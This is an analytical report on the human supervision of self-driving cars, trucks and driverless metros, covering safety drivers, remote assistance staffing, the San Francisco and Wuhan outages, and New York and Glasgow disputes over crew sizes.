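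California's three permits don't include a middle step in which a supervisor rides along away from the driving controls. Delhi's metro had such a step, with operators who roamed the train. Unlike them, a safety officer in a car's passenger seat still has a full view of the road. But the officer can't use the steering wheel or pedals and, without special controls, can do little more than request a stop.

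Putting the safety officer in the passenger seat can show whether the service still needs someone to steer, while keeping a person in the car to stop it and help passengers. But stopping is often not enough on a road, as in the Las Vegas shuttle collision. An officer in that seat probably does more to reassure passengers than to protect them, at least against dangers that the car must swerve or accelerate to avoid.

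### Waymo without safety drivers

Waymo moved to driverless service gradually, first at scale on roads around Phoenix, Arizona, with speed limits up to 45 mph. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles there with trained operators at the wheel. From January 2019 to September 2020 they drove only 65,000 miles without an operator. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a safety driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the company reports a 95% reduction, which implies about three instead of 58. Chance can strongly affect a count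 as small as three, but the reduction is probably still at least 85%.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, after studying about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo has described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so its analysis provides little evidence about freeways.

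The record is strong evidence that Waymo could safely remove its safety drivers on those streets, though it doesn't establish whether the cars would have been safer with someone watching. At an average of 20 mph, the cars drove for about 13.5 million hours. If safety drivers could have prevented a quarter of the 185 injury crashes, or about 46, each crash prevented would have taken nearly 300,000 hours of supervision. Any crashes that the safety drivers caused would reduce the benefit.

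### Tesla's monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes a human observer in the front seat of each car. The observer sat on the passenger side, as in Beijing's first step. Within days, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, was looking into reports that the cars were breaking traffic laws, so having a monitor on board did not prevent ordinary driving errors.

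In January 2026 Tesla began mixing a few cars without monitors into its Austin fleet, much as Paris converted Line 4 one train at a time. In early September it put passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later NHTSA said that it was in contact with the company and evaluating the vehicle's introduction (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Tesla could put a person back in a Cybercab, but that person could not steer, so restoring human supervision would be harder than in a Model Y.

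The Cybercab had eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Judging that record requires knowing how far the cars drove, who was at fault and how severe the crashes were. The insurers' institute examined 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and estimated that only 22% were serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to the Cybercab, about two of its eight crashes would be that serious.

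Tesla's robotaxis show a more worrying trend. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, analysed the crash reports that NHTSA publishes and found robotaxi crashes rising faster than miles. Motorhead also counted five interventions by remote operators, so some supervision seems to have moved out of the car rather than ended. Removing the monitors may have contributed to the rise in crashes, but so may a move to busier streets. To find out whether removing them contributed, Tesla would have to publish crashes and miles separately for cars with and without monitors.

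### Trucks and buses

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began a commercial service without drivers between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Less than three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", which he did not name.

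An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips, so the driverless service was not always unattended. Urmson maintained that the observer was unnecessary for safety and would not operate the truck even after moving to the front seat. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. These accounts differ on whether the observer would ever take control, which is the point that matters most for safety. Someone who can reach the wheel but expects never to use it will probably be slow to take over, so a company can't count on them to catch many failures.

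Urmson based his confidence on 2.7 million tests against nearly 10,000 requirements. The roughly 6,000 miles that the trucks had driven without a driver could add very little evidence, because trucks that fail dangerously once every 2,000 miles on average could still cover that distance without a dangerous failure. PACCAR's concern was also about the truck rather than the software that drove it. The motor controller in the Yokohama accident showed that this concern is legitimate. But Aurora's account gives no evidence that an observer could have detected a failing part better than the truck's own sensors.

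*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. In July the company introduced a second generation of driverless trucks with another manufacturer, International (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). PACCAR's request for an observer concerned its own vehicles, so it gives no reason to put one in the International trucks.

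Kodiak, a competitor of Aurora, still carries an observer between Dallas and Houston and plans to stop by the end of 2026. Kodiak says its trucks are completing the run without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). How much this proves depends on the number of runs. Even if the observer were needed on three runs in every hundred, a hundred runs in a row could pass without a takeover. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test self-driving trucks in California, where they must start with safety drivers regardless of their record in Texas.

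California is more cautious about buses. The new rules let public bodies and universities run automated transit vehicles weighing up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes), which allows a shuttle but not a full-size city bus. Heavier automated passenger vehicles remain generally illegal. Bus drivers also help passengers and deal with trouble on board, so an operator removing them would have to find other ways to do many of the same tasks as a driverless metro, but without station staff to help.

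### Leaving the freeway instead of restoring a driver

Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with roadworks on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

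On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It continues to carry passengers on ordinary streets without anyone at the wheel.

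Yokohama and Washington responded to accidents by putting people back at the controls, whereas Waymo paused passenger rides on freeways. It still tests there with trained specialists at the wheel, which the California DMV's order permits, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The public is no longer exposed to the fault, and Waymo can still collect the evidence it needs to fix it.

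Whether moving freeway trips to streets is safer than restoring a driver depends on where the failures happen. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a year, 20,000 of them on freeways. If it fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours on freeways and once in 50,000 hours on streets, it has 3.6 dangerous failures a year. If the fleet moves its freeway trips to streets and they take 50% longer, the total falls to 2.2. To match that, safety drivers on the freeway trips would have to catch 70% of the failures there, or more if they caused accidents themselves.

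Google's employees stopped watching the road on freeways, so 70% may be optimistic after a few months of uneventful trips. But a line of cones across a lane is easy for an attentive person to see, and professionals monitored by cameras should do much better than those employees did. Cost and staffing probably decide what a large robotaxi service does. A company that has already removed most of its safety drivers can change a map in a day, but would need weeks or months to hire and train enough people to cover its freeway trips.

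Restricting where a car may drive works only if its failures are concentrated in places it can reliably avoid. Waymo's cars did not always respond properly to work zones, so instructing them to avoid work zones would have failed in the same way. The DMV had to exclude freeways altogether. Ordinary streets have work zones too, but a crash at 35 mph involves less than a third of the energy of one at 65 mph.

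Some faults can't be confined in this way. The Tempe car's fault in tracking pedestrians, for example, could have shown up on almost any street. With a fault like that, a company has to restore a capable supervisor or stop driving until it fixes the problem.

Under California's new rules, the DMV can suspend a company's permit or limit its fleet size, locations, speeds and the weather in which it operates. Local emergency officials can also temporarily declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Railways have similar options, such as the 40 km/h limit in one of the Japanese panel's designs, but few metros could close their most difficult section and still run a useful service.

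To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. The May pause is a reason for caution, because the company resumed after its first attempt at a fix and the incursions continued. Restricting the operating domain protects people while engineers work on a fault, but it doesn't improve the car's ability to handle the situations it now avoids.

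### Comparing crashes with and without a safety driver

Waymo's cars with specialists aboard and its driverless cars now run on different kinds of road, so comparing their crash rates would reveal little about the value of a safety driver. The same problem affects most published records.

The insurers' institute found 89 crashes involving Waymo cars that were probably serious enough to report to the police, 64 in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. These counts don't show whether driverless cars crash more often, because they don't account for miles driven. The driverless cars had about 1.3 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Calculating a comparable rate for supervised cars would require their mileage over the same period, and the institute could not get mileage for companies other than Waymo.

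Even with the right mileage, comparing crash rates with and without safety drivers would be biased. Companies use safety drivers with new software and in new cities, and remove them where the car already performs well. Supervised cars could therefore have a higher crash rate even if every safety driver made their car safer.

Waymo's early figures from Phoenix come closest to a fair comparison of supervised and driverless cars, because both groups were of the same type and drove in the same area at about the same time. But a rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles would produce about eight crashes in the 6.1 million supervised miles and fewer than 0.1 in the 65,000 driverless miles, so even a driverless record with no crashes would have been compatible with a rate many times higher.

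A company could better measure the effect of safety drivers by assigning them at random to some of its cars and running all the cars with the same software, on the same streets and at the same hours. It would need many millions of miles to detect a difference in injury crashes, and would probably replace the software before then. Researchers can use crash records to compare driverless cars with human drivers, as they now do with Waymo's on city streets, but they can't yet use them to measure how much a safety driver improves or reduces safety.

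## Supervising from a control room

A train or car with no staff on board usually has people who can help it over a data link. Some watch a whole fleet and answer alarms, some advise a vehicle when its software requests help, and a few can drive a vehicle remotely.

| | Watching a fleet | Advising a vehicle | Driving remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Positions and alarms, with camera pictures when needed | The scene around one vehicle, often with its proposed plan | Live video of the road or track ahead |
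| What they can command | Hold, stop or divert trains; speak to passengers | Approve a plan or suggest another | Speed, brakes and, on a road, steering |
| Effect of a half-second delay | Very little | Usually small | Can cause a collision |
| If nobody answers | The train waits, or continues to the next suitable place | The vehicle resolves the problem, waits or pulls over | The vehicle has to stop itself |

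### Watching a fleet

Metro controllers can't watch every carriage at once, so when an alarm goes off on a train or platform, they rely on voice links and automatic camera pictures, both of which the Office of Rail and Road requires. If an obstacle sensor or a blocked door stops a train, an authorised person must record the cause before the train restarts.

This record should discourage controllers from clearing alarms by reflex, which is tempting when most alarms are false. Keeping it also makes each incident take longer to handle, so the control room needs more people.

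When a train reports a safety-critical fault, the controllers decide whether to stop it at once or take it out of service at the next opportunity. During an emergency at a station, they can make trains stop before the station or pass through it without stopping. Other responses are automatic. If someone sets off an alarm on a platform with no train, the next train must enter slowly enough for its obstacle detection to stop it in time.

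A short delay in the connection hardly matters, because a controller needs several seconds just to take in an alarm. For the same reason, controllers can do little about a danger that develops within seconds, such as the wrong-way train in Yokohama, which they learned about only when it crashed. Losing the connection is more serious because it leaves passengers with nobody to talk to.

### Advising a vehicle that requests help

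In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its agents do not monitor cars continuously. The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and an available agent answers within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves most of them before an agent answers.

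Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area. It stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car checks whether the manoeuvre is safe before carrying it out.

The companies have also planned for requests that nobody answers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that an Aurora truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's car loses its connection, it stops in a safe position, moving to one if necessary.

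A remote agent who advises a car only on request doesn't lose attention over a long watch, but starts each request without having seen what led up to it. The process operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn the state of the plant, whereas a remote agent has only seconds to understand the situation. The car can save time by proposing a plan, because approving a route is quicker than working one out. But the agent then sees the car's interpretation first, and may accept a mistake in it when in a hurry.

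The companies' main safeguard against bad advice is that the vehicle can reject it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case where this failed. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal. A car can reject a path that would hit something it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself, which is when it most needs advice.

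Markey's office also compared the average one-way delays on the companies' data links, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's link takes about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. The office asks whether delay contributed to the school bus incident but gives no evidence that it did. A quarter of a second seems an unlikely explanation, since a bus normally keeps its stop sign out for much longer.

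Fatigue may be a bigger problem than delay. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Agents at May Mobility, another developer, work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The German rail experiments suggest that answering varied requests is less tiring than watching a track, but they lasted only two hours, which is too short to justify a 12-hour night shift.

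### Driving from a distance

Remote driving depends much more on the connection, because the person must keep correcting the vehicle's path using delayed images. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph, not counting the distance it covers while the driver reacts and the command reaches the car.

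Companies restrict remote driving to very low speeds. In a letter, Tesla describes it as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't exceed 10 mph. The system checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Tesla's operators can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its destination.

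Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, the company had used the tool only in training.

When a controller remotely drives an empty metro train to recover it after a failure, the British regulator requires a clear view of the track ahead and a set speed limit.

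With these arrangements, the vehicle still has to avoid collisions by itself. A person who can take over only at walking pace can clear a blocked lane, but can't act as a remote safety driver and swerve to avoid a cyclist.

### The European main-line tests

Between June and September 2025, Dutch Railways (NS) tested automatic driving with remote backup on an ordinary main line, as part of an EU research programme. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A modified passenger train made 49 runs at GoA4 between Hengelo and Enschede, in the east of the Netherlands, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes.

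The line is 8 kilometres long and has three level crossings, and other trains were running as usual. The test train carried a safety driver, a supervisor who could also stop the test, and technical staff, but no passengers. For some scenarios, a remote driver took part from a control centre in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away.

Once the system was stable, the train could follow a timetable, stop in the right place, couple to another train, uncouple and shut itself down. It also worked out its own position at the start of a run. The remote driver could stop the train, switch to remote driving and continue the journey. The driver could also take over this way when the train had stopped itself after a fault.

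The first week was difficult because so many updated systems had to work together that engineers struggled to find the cause of each problem. The safety driver had to take over when the train could not determine its position, failed to restart after a station stop, or approached obstacles, and when discrepancies in other trains' timetables required manual driving to keep the timing right. Even at the end, a person had to enter the train's running number after it changed cabs and test the brakes after it uncoupled.

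Observers counted the interventions on each run, but Braakman and colleagues report only that "several" were necessary, mostly in the early days. The 49 runs also exclude those that people drove manually because of technical or operational restrictions. The trial therefore gives no reliable rate of intervention. By the rule of three, even 9.75 hours without a dangerous failure would be compatible with a rate of about one every three hours.

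The obstacle tests were encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The train detected every obstacle in its way, including a mannequin in a reflective vest, while running at 20 km/h in a shunting yard in dry daylight. The team made at least ten runs with mannequins, but ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 26%. The system also slowed the train for people standing safely behind the platform line, and it sometimes mistook trains on neighbouring tracks for obstacles.

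Speed is the main limitation. The line's speed limit is 125 km/h, but the cameras used in the moving tests reliably detected a person at about 50 metres, which is enough distance to stop from 34 km/h. From 80 km/h, the train needs 247 metres. By the paper's figures for delay and braking, a train at 80 km/h that detected a person 50 metres ahead would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them.

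At those speeds, a remote driver using the same cameras would not see a person on the track any sooner. Neither the sensors nor the control centre could do what the safety driver and the level-crossing barriers did. Braakman and colleagues suggest adding sensors beside the track at curves and level crossings, and considering a much lower speed limit. They also point out that the trial left out breakdowns and emergencies, the main reasons for having a remote backup.

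### How many people it takes

Remote supervision saves labour only if one person can look after several vehicles. If each of N vehicles needs help h times an hour, for t hours each time, N × h × t people are busy on average. For example, 600 cars that each need one minute of help twice an hour occupy an average of 600 × 2 × 1/60 = 20 people.

Requests arrive unevenly, so 20 people would often be too few. If the cars need help independently of each other, the number needing it at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, and 30 people are enough about 99% of the time. A larger fleet needs fewer spare people per car, because random peaks and lulls partly cancel out.

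Requests for help don't average out across a fleet when one event stops many vehicles. If all 600 cars need a minute of help at once, 30 people take 20 minutes to help them all. Helping every car within two minutes would take 300 people, 15 times as many as the average load requires.

The delays get worse if the cars soon need help again. Suppose traffic lights fail across a city, and each car drives for three minutes after getting help before it meets another junction it can't handle. The 30 people still help 30 cars a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets help every 20 minutes. It spends three of those minutes driving, one getting help and 16 waiting. At any moment, about 480 of the 600 cars are standing still in the queue.

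The average is just as misleading on a railway. Passengers on Helsinki's metro pulled an emergency handle 621 times in five years. If each incident took up ten minutes of a controller's time, they would occupy about 0.002 controllers on average. But if a power failure stopped 30 trains between stations and three controllers spent ten minutes on each, passengers on the last train would wait 100 minutes. A railway has to staff its control room for the power failure, or have people elsewhere it can call in quickly.

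Few companies publish the ratio of vehicles to remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Many of those cars are parked at any given time. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so if moving cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at once, or 17 per agent. Even if the agents were never idle, each moving car would get only about three and a half minutes of help an hour.

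Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of agents to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair conclusion about the total amount of help, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars request it. All seven companies refused to give Markey's office that figure.

Human Progress also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. If every vehicle needed a minute of help at once, one operator for three vehicles would clear the queue in three minutes, while one for 43 would take 43 minutes. The stricter ratio is expensive on a normal day, when most operators have nothing to do.

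### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. Some cars waited for an answer at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

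Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of these. Even if every stop had taken five minutes of an agent's time, the work would have occupied an average of only 12 agents over those 11 hours. The agents fell behind because so many requests came at once. If all 829 cars had needed a minute of help at the same moment, even 70 agents with no other cities to look after would have taken about 12 minutes to answer them.

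After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo was also slow to answer its hotline for emergency services.

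Waiting for confirmation at a junction is a cautious choice for one car, but when many cars wait, the danger shifts from their passengers to people elsewhere whose ambulances may be delayed. A safety driver in each car could have driven it across the junction or out of the way without queuing for help.

Waymo's fixes mainly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need less confirmation, and an alert warns staff when requests about unlit traffic signals suddenly rise. Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring enough agents for the worst hour of the year. However, Waymo must foresee the next event that will trigger requests across the whole fleet, and cars that cross junctions without confirmation when the signals are out lose a second check.

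### Wuhan, March 2026

More agents would not help if the vehicles can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

A failed connection may have caused a larger breakdown in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. More than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

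The emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer hotlines were busy, so some passengers called the police. Other vehicles ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. Officers and company staff evacuated passengers car by car and towed the cars away, and did not finish until the early hours, TechNode reports.

The cause remains uncertain. A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation. Chinese authorities responded by suspending new licences for Level 4 vehicles and ordering local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

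If the connection fails, passengers lose both the remote staff and their means of calling them. This is why British rules require a metro's voice link to keep working when the power fails. A car also needs to be able to get out of traffic without help, as the American companies promise theirs can.

Some stoppages need people on site even when the connection is working. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road. A remote agent cannot move a car with a flat battery, so a company also needs enough recovery crews, and they have to get through the same traffic.

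## Public trust, jobs and law as reasons to keep staff on board

A railway may keep staff on board to reassure passengers, protect jobs or comply with the law, even when its trains drive themselves, control-room staff monitor them and crews are available to rescue them. More testing of the automation won't settle whether those reasons still apply.

### What passengers want from staff

Delhi's metro company kept operators on its Pink Line to give passengers confidence and assistance. Passengers may gain confidence in the driving after enough uneventful journeys, but they will still want help if they feel threatened by another passenger.

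In New York, where most subway trains carry both a driver and a conductor who works the doors, riders appear to value the crew's help. The Transport Workers Union's *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* reports a February 2026 poll of 1,517 transit riders. It found that 86% believed uniformed conductors deter crime and harassment, and 84% thought it critical to have two trained crew members in fires, medical emergencies and evacuations. Better automated driving would not address these concerns. The poll also found that 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews, while 61% opposed one-person crews and the same share opposed fully automated trains.

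With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the results by only about 2.5 percentage points, so the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions matter more. The union was campaigning for a law requiring two-person crews, and only 52% of the respondents came from New York City. Oddly, at least 26% of respondents must have supported such a law without opposing one-person crews. Opposition to removing the whole crew was also no higher than opposition to removing one member, so some people may not have thought much about the difference.

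How people travel is a useful check on what they tell pollsters. Many people ride Paris's driverless Line 4, so they will evidently board an unattended train when it is convenient. But a commuter with no good alternative might board it and still dislike it.

A railway could find out more by interviewing the same passengers before it withdraws staff and again some months later. It should do the same on a line where nothing has changed, because a rise in crime could alter opinions on both lines. During the nine months when Delhi had operators on alternate trains, the company could have tested opinion even more directly by counting how many people let an unattended train go and waited for the next one.

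In Japan, officials at JR Kyushu plan to build up operating experience to ensure passenger confidence, according to Fukuoka Now. This is sensible, but passengers who have only ridden with staff on board may trust the staff rather than the train. Seeing someone at the front may even make them think the train needs watching. A railway that keeps staff for reassurance should therefore decide in advance how it will judge when passengers no longer need that reassurance.

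### The unions' case

Unions base much of their case on emergencies. New York *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026), which the Transport Workers Union backs, justifies a second crew member by the need to protect passengers in an emergency in a tunnel or on a bridge. People who climb down from a stalled subway train may end up beside a live rail, so someone has to keep them on board or lead them out safely. A lone driver at the front may struggle to reach the back of a packed train.

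The bill weakens this argument by exaggerating the crowding. It puts the average rush-hour load at more than 10,000 passengers a train, which would be about 1,000 in each car of a ten-car train. A car holds a few hundred at most, which is still a lot for one person to evacuate.

Some passengers need help on ordinary days too. Blind riders such as Rasheta Bunting depend on conductors to board safely, according to Briefly's news summary *NY lawmakers, transit union makes fresh push to enshrine 2-person subway crews*. The British regulator asks operators of unattended trains to consider what information passengers with impaired sight or hearing need, but an announcement can't guide someone to a door.

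The argument about assaults is plausible but harder to assess, because the union's poll measured whether people believe conductors deter crime, not whether they do. New York could compare crime on trains with and without conductors, but it would have to account for other differences between them. Its one-person trains include shuttles and off-peak services, which differ from crowded rush-hour trains in more than staffing.

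Glasgow's plans go further than New York's because they would leave most trains with no staff. When SPT, which runs the Subway, announced the plans, Pat McIlvogue of the union Unite asked what would happen when something went wrong, and whether trains packed with Rangers football fans would run without staff. McIlvogue also demanded no compulsory redundancies, The Herald reported.

McIlvogue objected to the combined effect of having no staff in ticket offices, on platforms or on trains. This is a stronger argument than an objection to unattended trains alone. A railway can make up for having no staff on a train by having staff at the next station, but not if it removes them as well.

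### What the operators offer in return

SPT replied that it would keep staff on the busiest trains and always have staff somewhere in the system. It also said it was looking at how best to use its front-line staff after the change.

Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *The Benefits of Automation* (2020) describes how such a system might work on MetroLink, a planned metro in Dublin. In its imagined example, a passenger faints on a southbound train. The control room finds the nearest member of staff, who is on a northbound train entering the next station, and sends them across to the southbound platform. The passenger's train waits there while the staff member helps, and is delayed by four minutes.

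The example comes from a paper promoting automation, and it suits the paper's case that a member of staff is close by. If the nearest one were two stations away, the passenger would wait longer. Still, one roaming team can cover many trains if incidents are rare and trains can reach the next station. The team is much less useful when a power failure strands several trains between stations.

Operators can also offer passengers a better service. In Glasgow, SPT plans to run trains every three minutes, and as often as every two minutes around football matches, compared with every four minutes before the upgrade. According to STV News' *Glasgow Subway opening hours to increase after plans approved*, Sunday service will run from 6.30 a.m. to 11.30 p.m. instead of from 10 a.m. to 6.12 p.m., and trains will run an hour later on Fridays and Saturdays.

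Those longer hours will cost £900,000 a year even with nobody driving, presumably because the Subway still needs power, maintenance and other staff. They add about 560 hours of service a year, so each extra hour costs roughly £1,600. SPT earns an average of £1.80 per journey and would need 500,000 more journeys a year to cover the cost, or about 890 for every extra hour. When SPT announced its plans for unattended trains, the Subway carried about 13 million passengers a year, or roughly 2,300 for each hour it was open. To cover their cost, the new hours therefore have to be about 40% as busy as the average existing hour, not counting passengers who merely switch from an earlier train.

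SPT will review the longer hours over two years to check that they are effective and affordable. A Sunday evening service may win over passengers, but drivers also need to know what their jobs will be, and the review does not cover staffing on trains. SPT says it is still in "significant, ongoing discussions" with the union about staffing.

The conflict is milder where a railway can't recruit enough people. JR Kyushu gives staff shortages as a reason for automating, and its GoA2.5 trains still carry one staff member each. The union may still object that the new job takes less training than a driver's, so it could pay less, but the railway isn't proposing to eliminate the new job.

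A railway with plenty of staff can avoid redundancies by not replacing people who leave, but this is slow. If 5% leave each year, about 60% of the original staff remain after ten years. A long period with staff on board can therefore be a way to keep a promise to the workforce, and the company should plan for its savings to arrive slowly.

### New York's dispute over crew size

New York's dispute is about whether trains need a conductor as well as a driver. Removing the conductor would still leave a driver on board, but the dispute shows how politics can determine the number of staff on a train.

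The New York City subway already runs some trains with only a driver. Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025) lists services on the A, G, M and 5 lines and the shuttles, and dates the practice to 2005. *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing*, from the riders' advocacy group Effective Transit Alliance, dates it to 1996 and describes it as safe and successful.

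In 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on every train of two or more cars, by 144 votes to 0 in one house and 57 to 2 in the other. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December (Lassen, 2025, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). She objected that it would cost up to $10 million a year and limit the benefits of investment in modern trains and signals.

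Opponents of the bill had new evidence from New York University, where researchers compiled data on more than 400 transit lines around the world. Only 6% of the lines had two operators, and the other 94% had one or none, according to Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. This is good evidence that smaller crews are workable on many kinds of line. It is weaker evidence about any particular New York line, because the count gives a short modern line the same weight as a long, crowded one. Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) misstates the result as 94% of trains rather than lines.

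In June 2026 the legislature passed another bill, which would keep two-person crews on the lines that now have them and exempt services already allowed to run without a conductor (Stark-Miller, 2026, *Subway staffing*). It would add few staff, if any, but would stop the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, from extending one-person operation. Hochul opposed this bill too, and Streetsblog's *Friday Headlines* rated its chances as poor. In August the New York State Senate still listed it as passed by both houses, with no decision from the governor.

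The veto did not take conductors off any trains. John Chiarello, the union's local president, said the union's contract already prohibited the MTA from extending one-person operation on its own. That contract was due to expire in May 2026, but New York law generally keeps the terms of an expired public-sector contract in force until a new one replaces it.

Chiarello negotiated a replacement, but the union's executive committee rejected it on 20 November. Two union sources attributed the rejection to tougher penalties for chronic absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). The full executive board still had to consider the deal but looked unlikely to approve it. Even if it did, the national union's president, John Samuelsen, could refuse to sign, as The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract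 over concessions* (2026) reported earlier that month. Most trains keep their conductors for now.

If a contract sets the crew size, the MTA could offer the union higher pay or guaranteed jobs in return for smaller crews. A law requiring the same crew would prevent that bargain even if both sides wanted it.

### When a staffing law helps

Legislators can keep reintroducing a staffing rule without reconsidering the reasons for it. Versions of New York's bill have appeared in every session since 2009. The 2026 text still refers to the "recent conviction" of a man who planned to attack the subway and pleaded guilty in 2010. A conductor might well help after an attack, but the legislature has repeated this argument for 16 years without showing how much difference a conductor would make.

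The Effective Transit Alliance compared the 2025 bill to requiring an operator in every elevator in the city. The comparison fits some of a conductor's routine work, such as closing the doors. It fits emergencies less well, because an elevator carries a few people for a minute or so inside a building, while a subway train may have to unload hundreds in a tunnel. The comparison also fits an unattended train better than a one-person train, which still has a driver.

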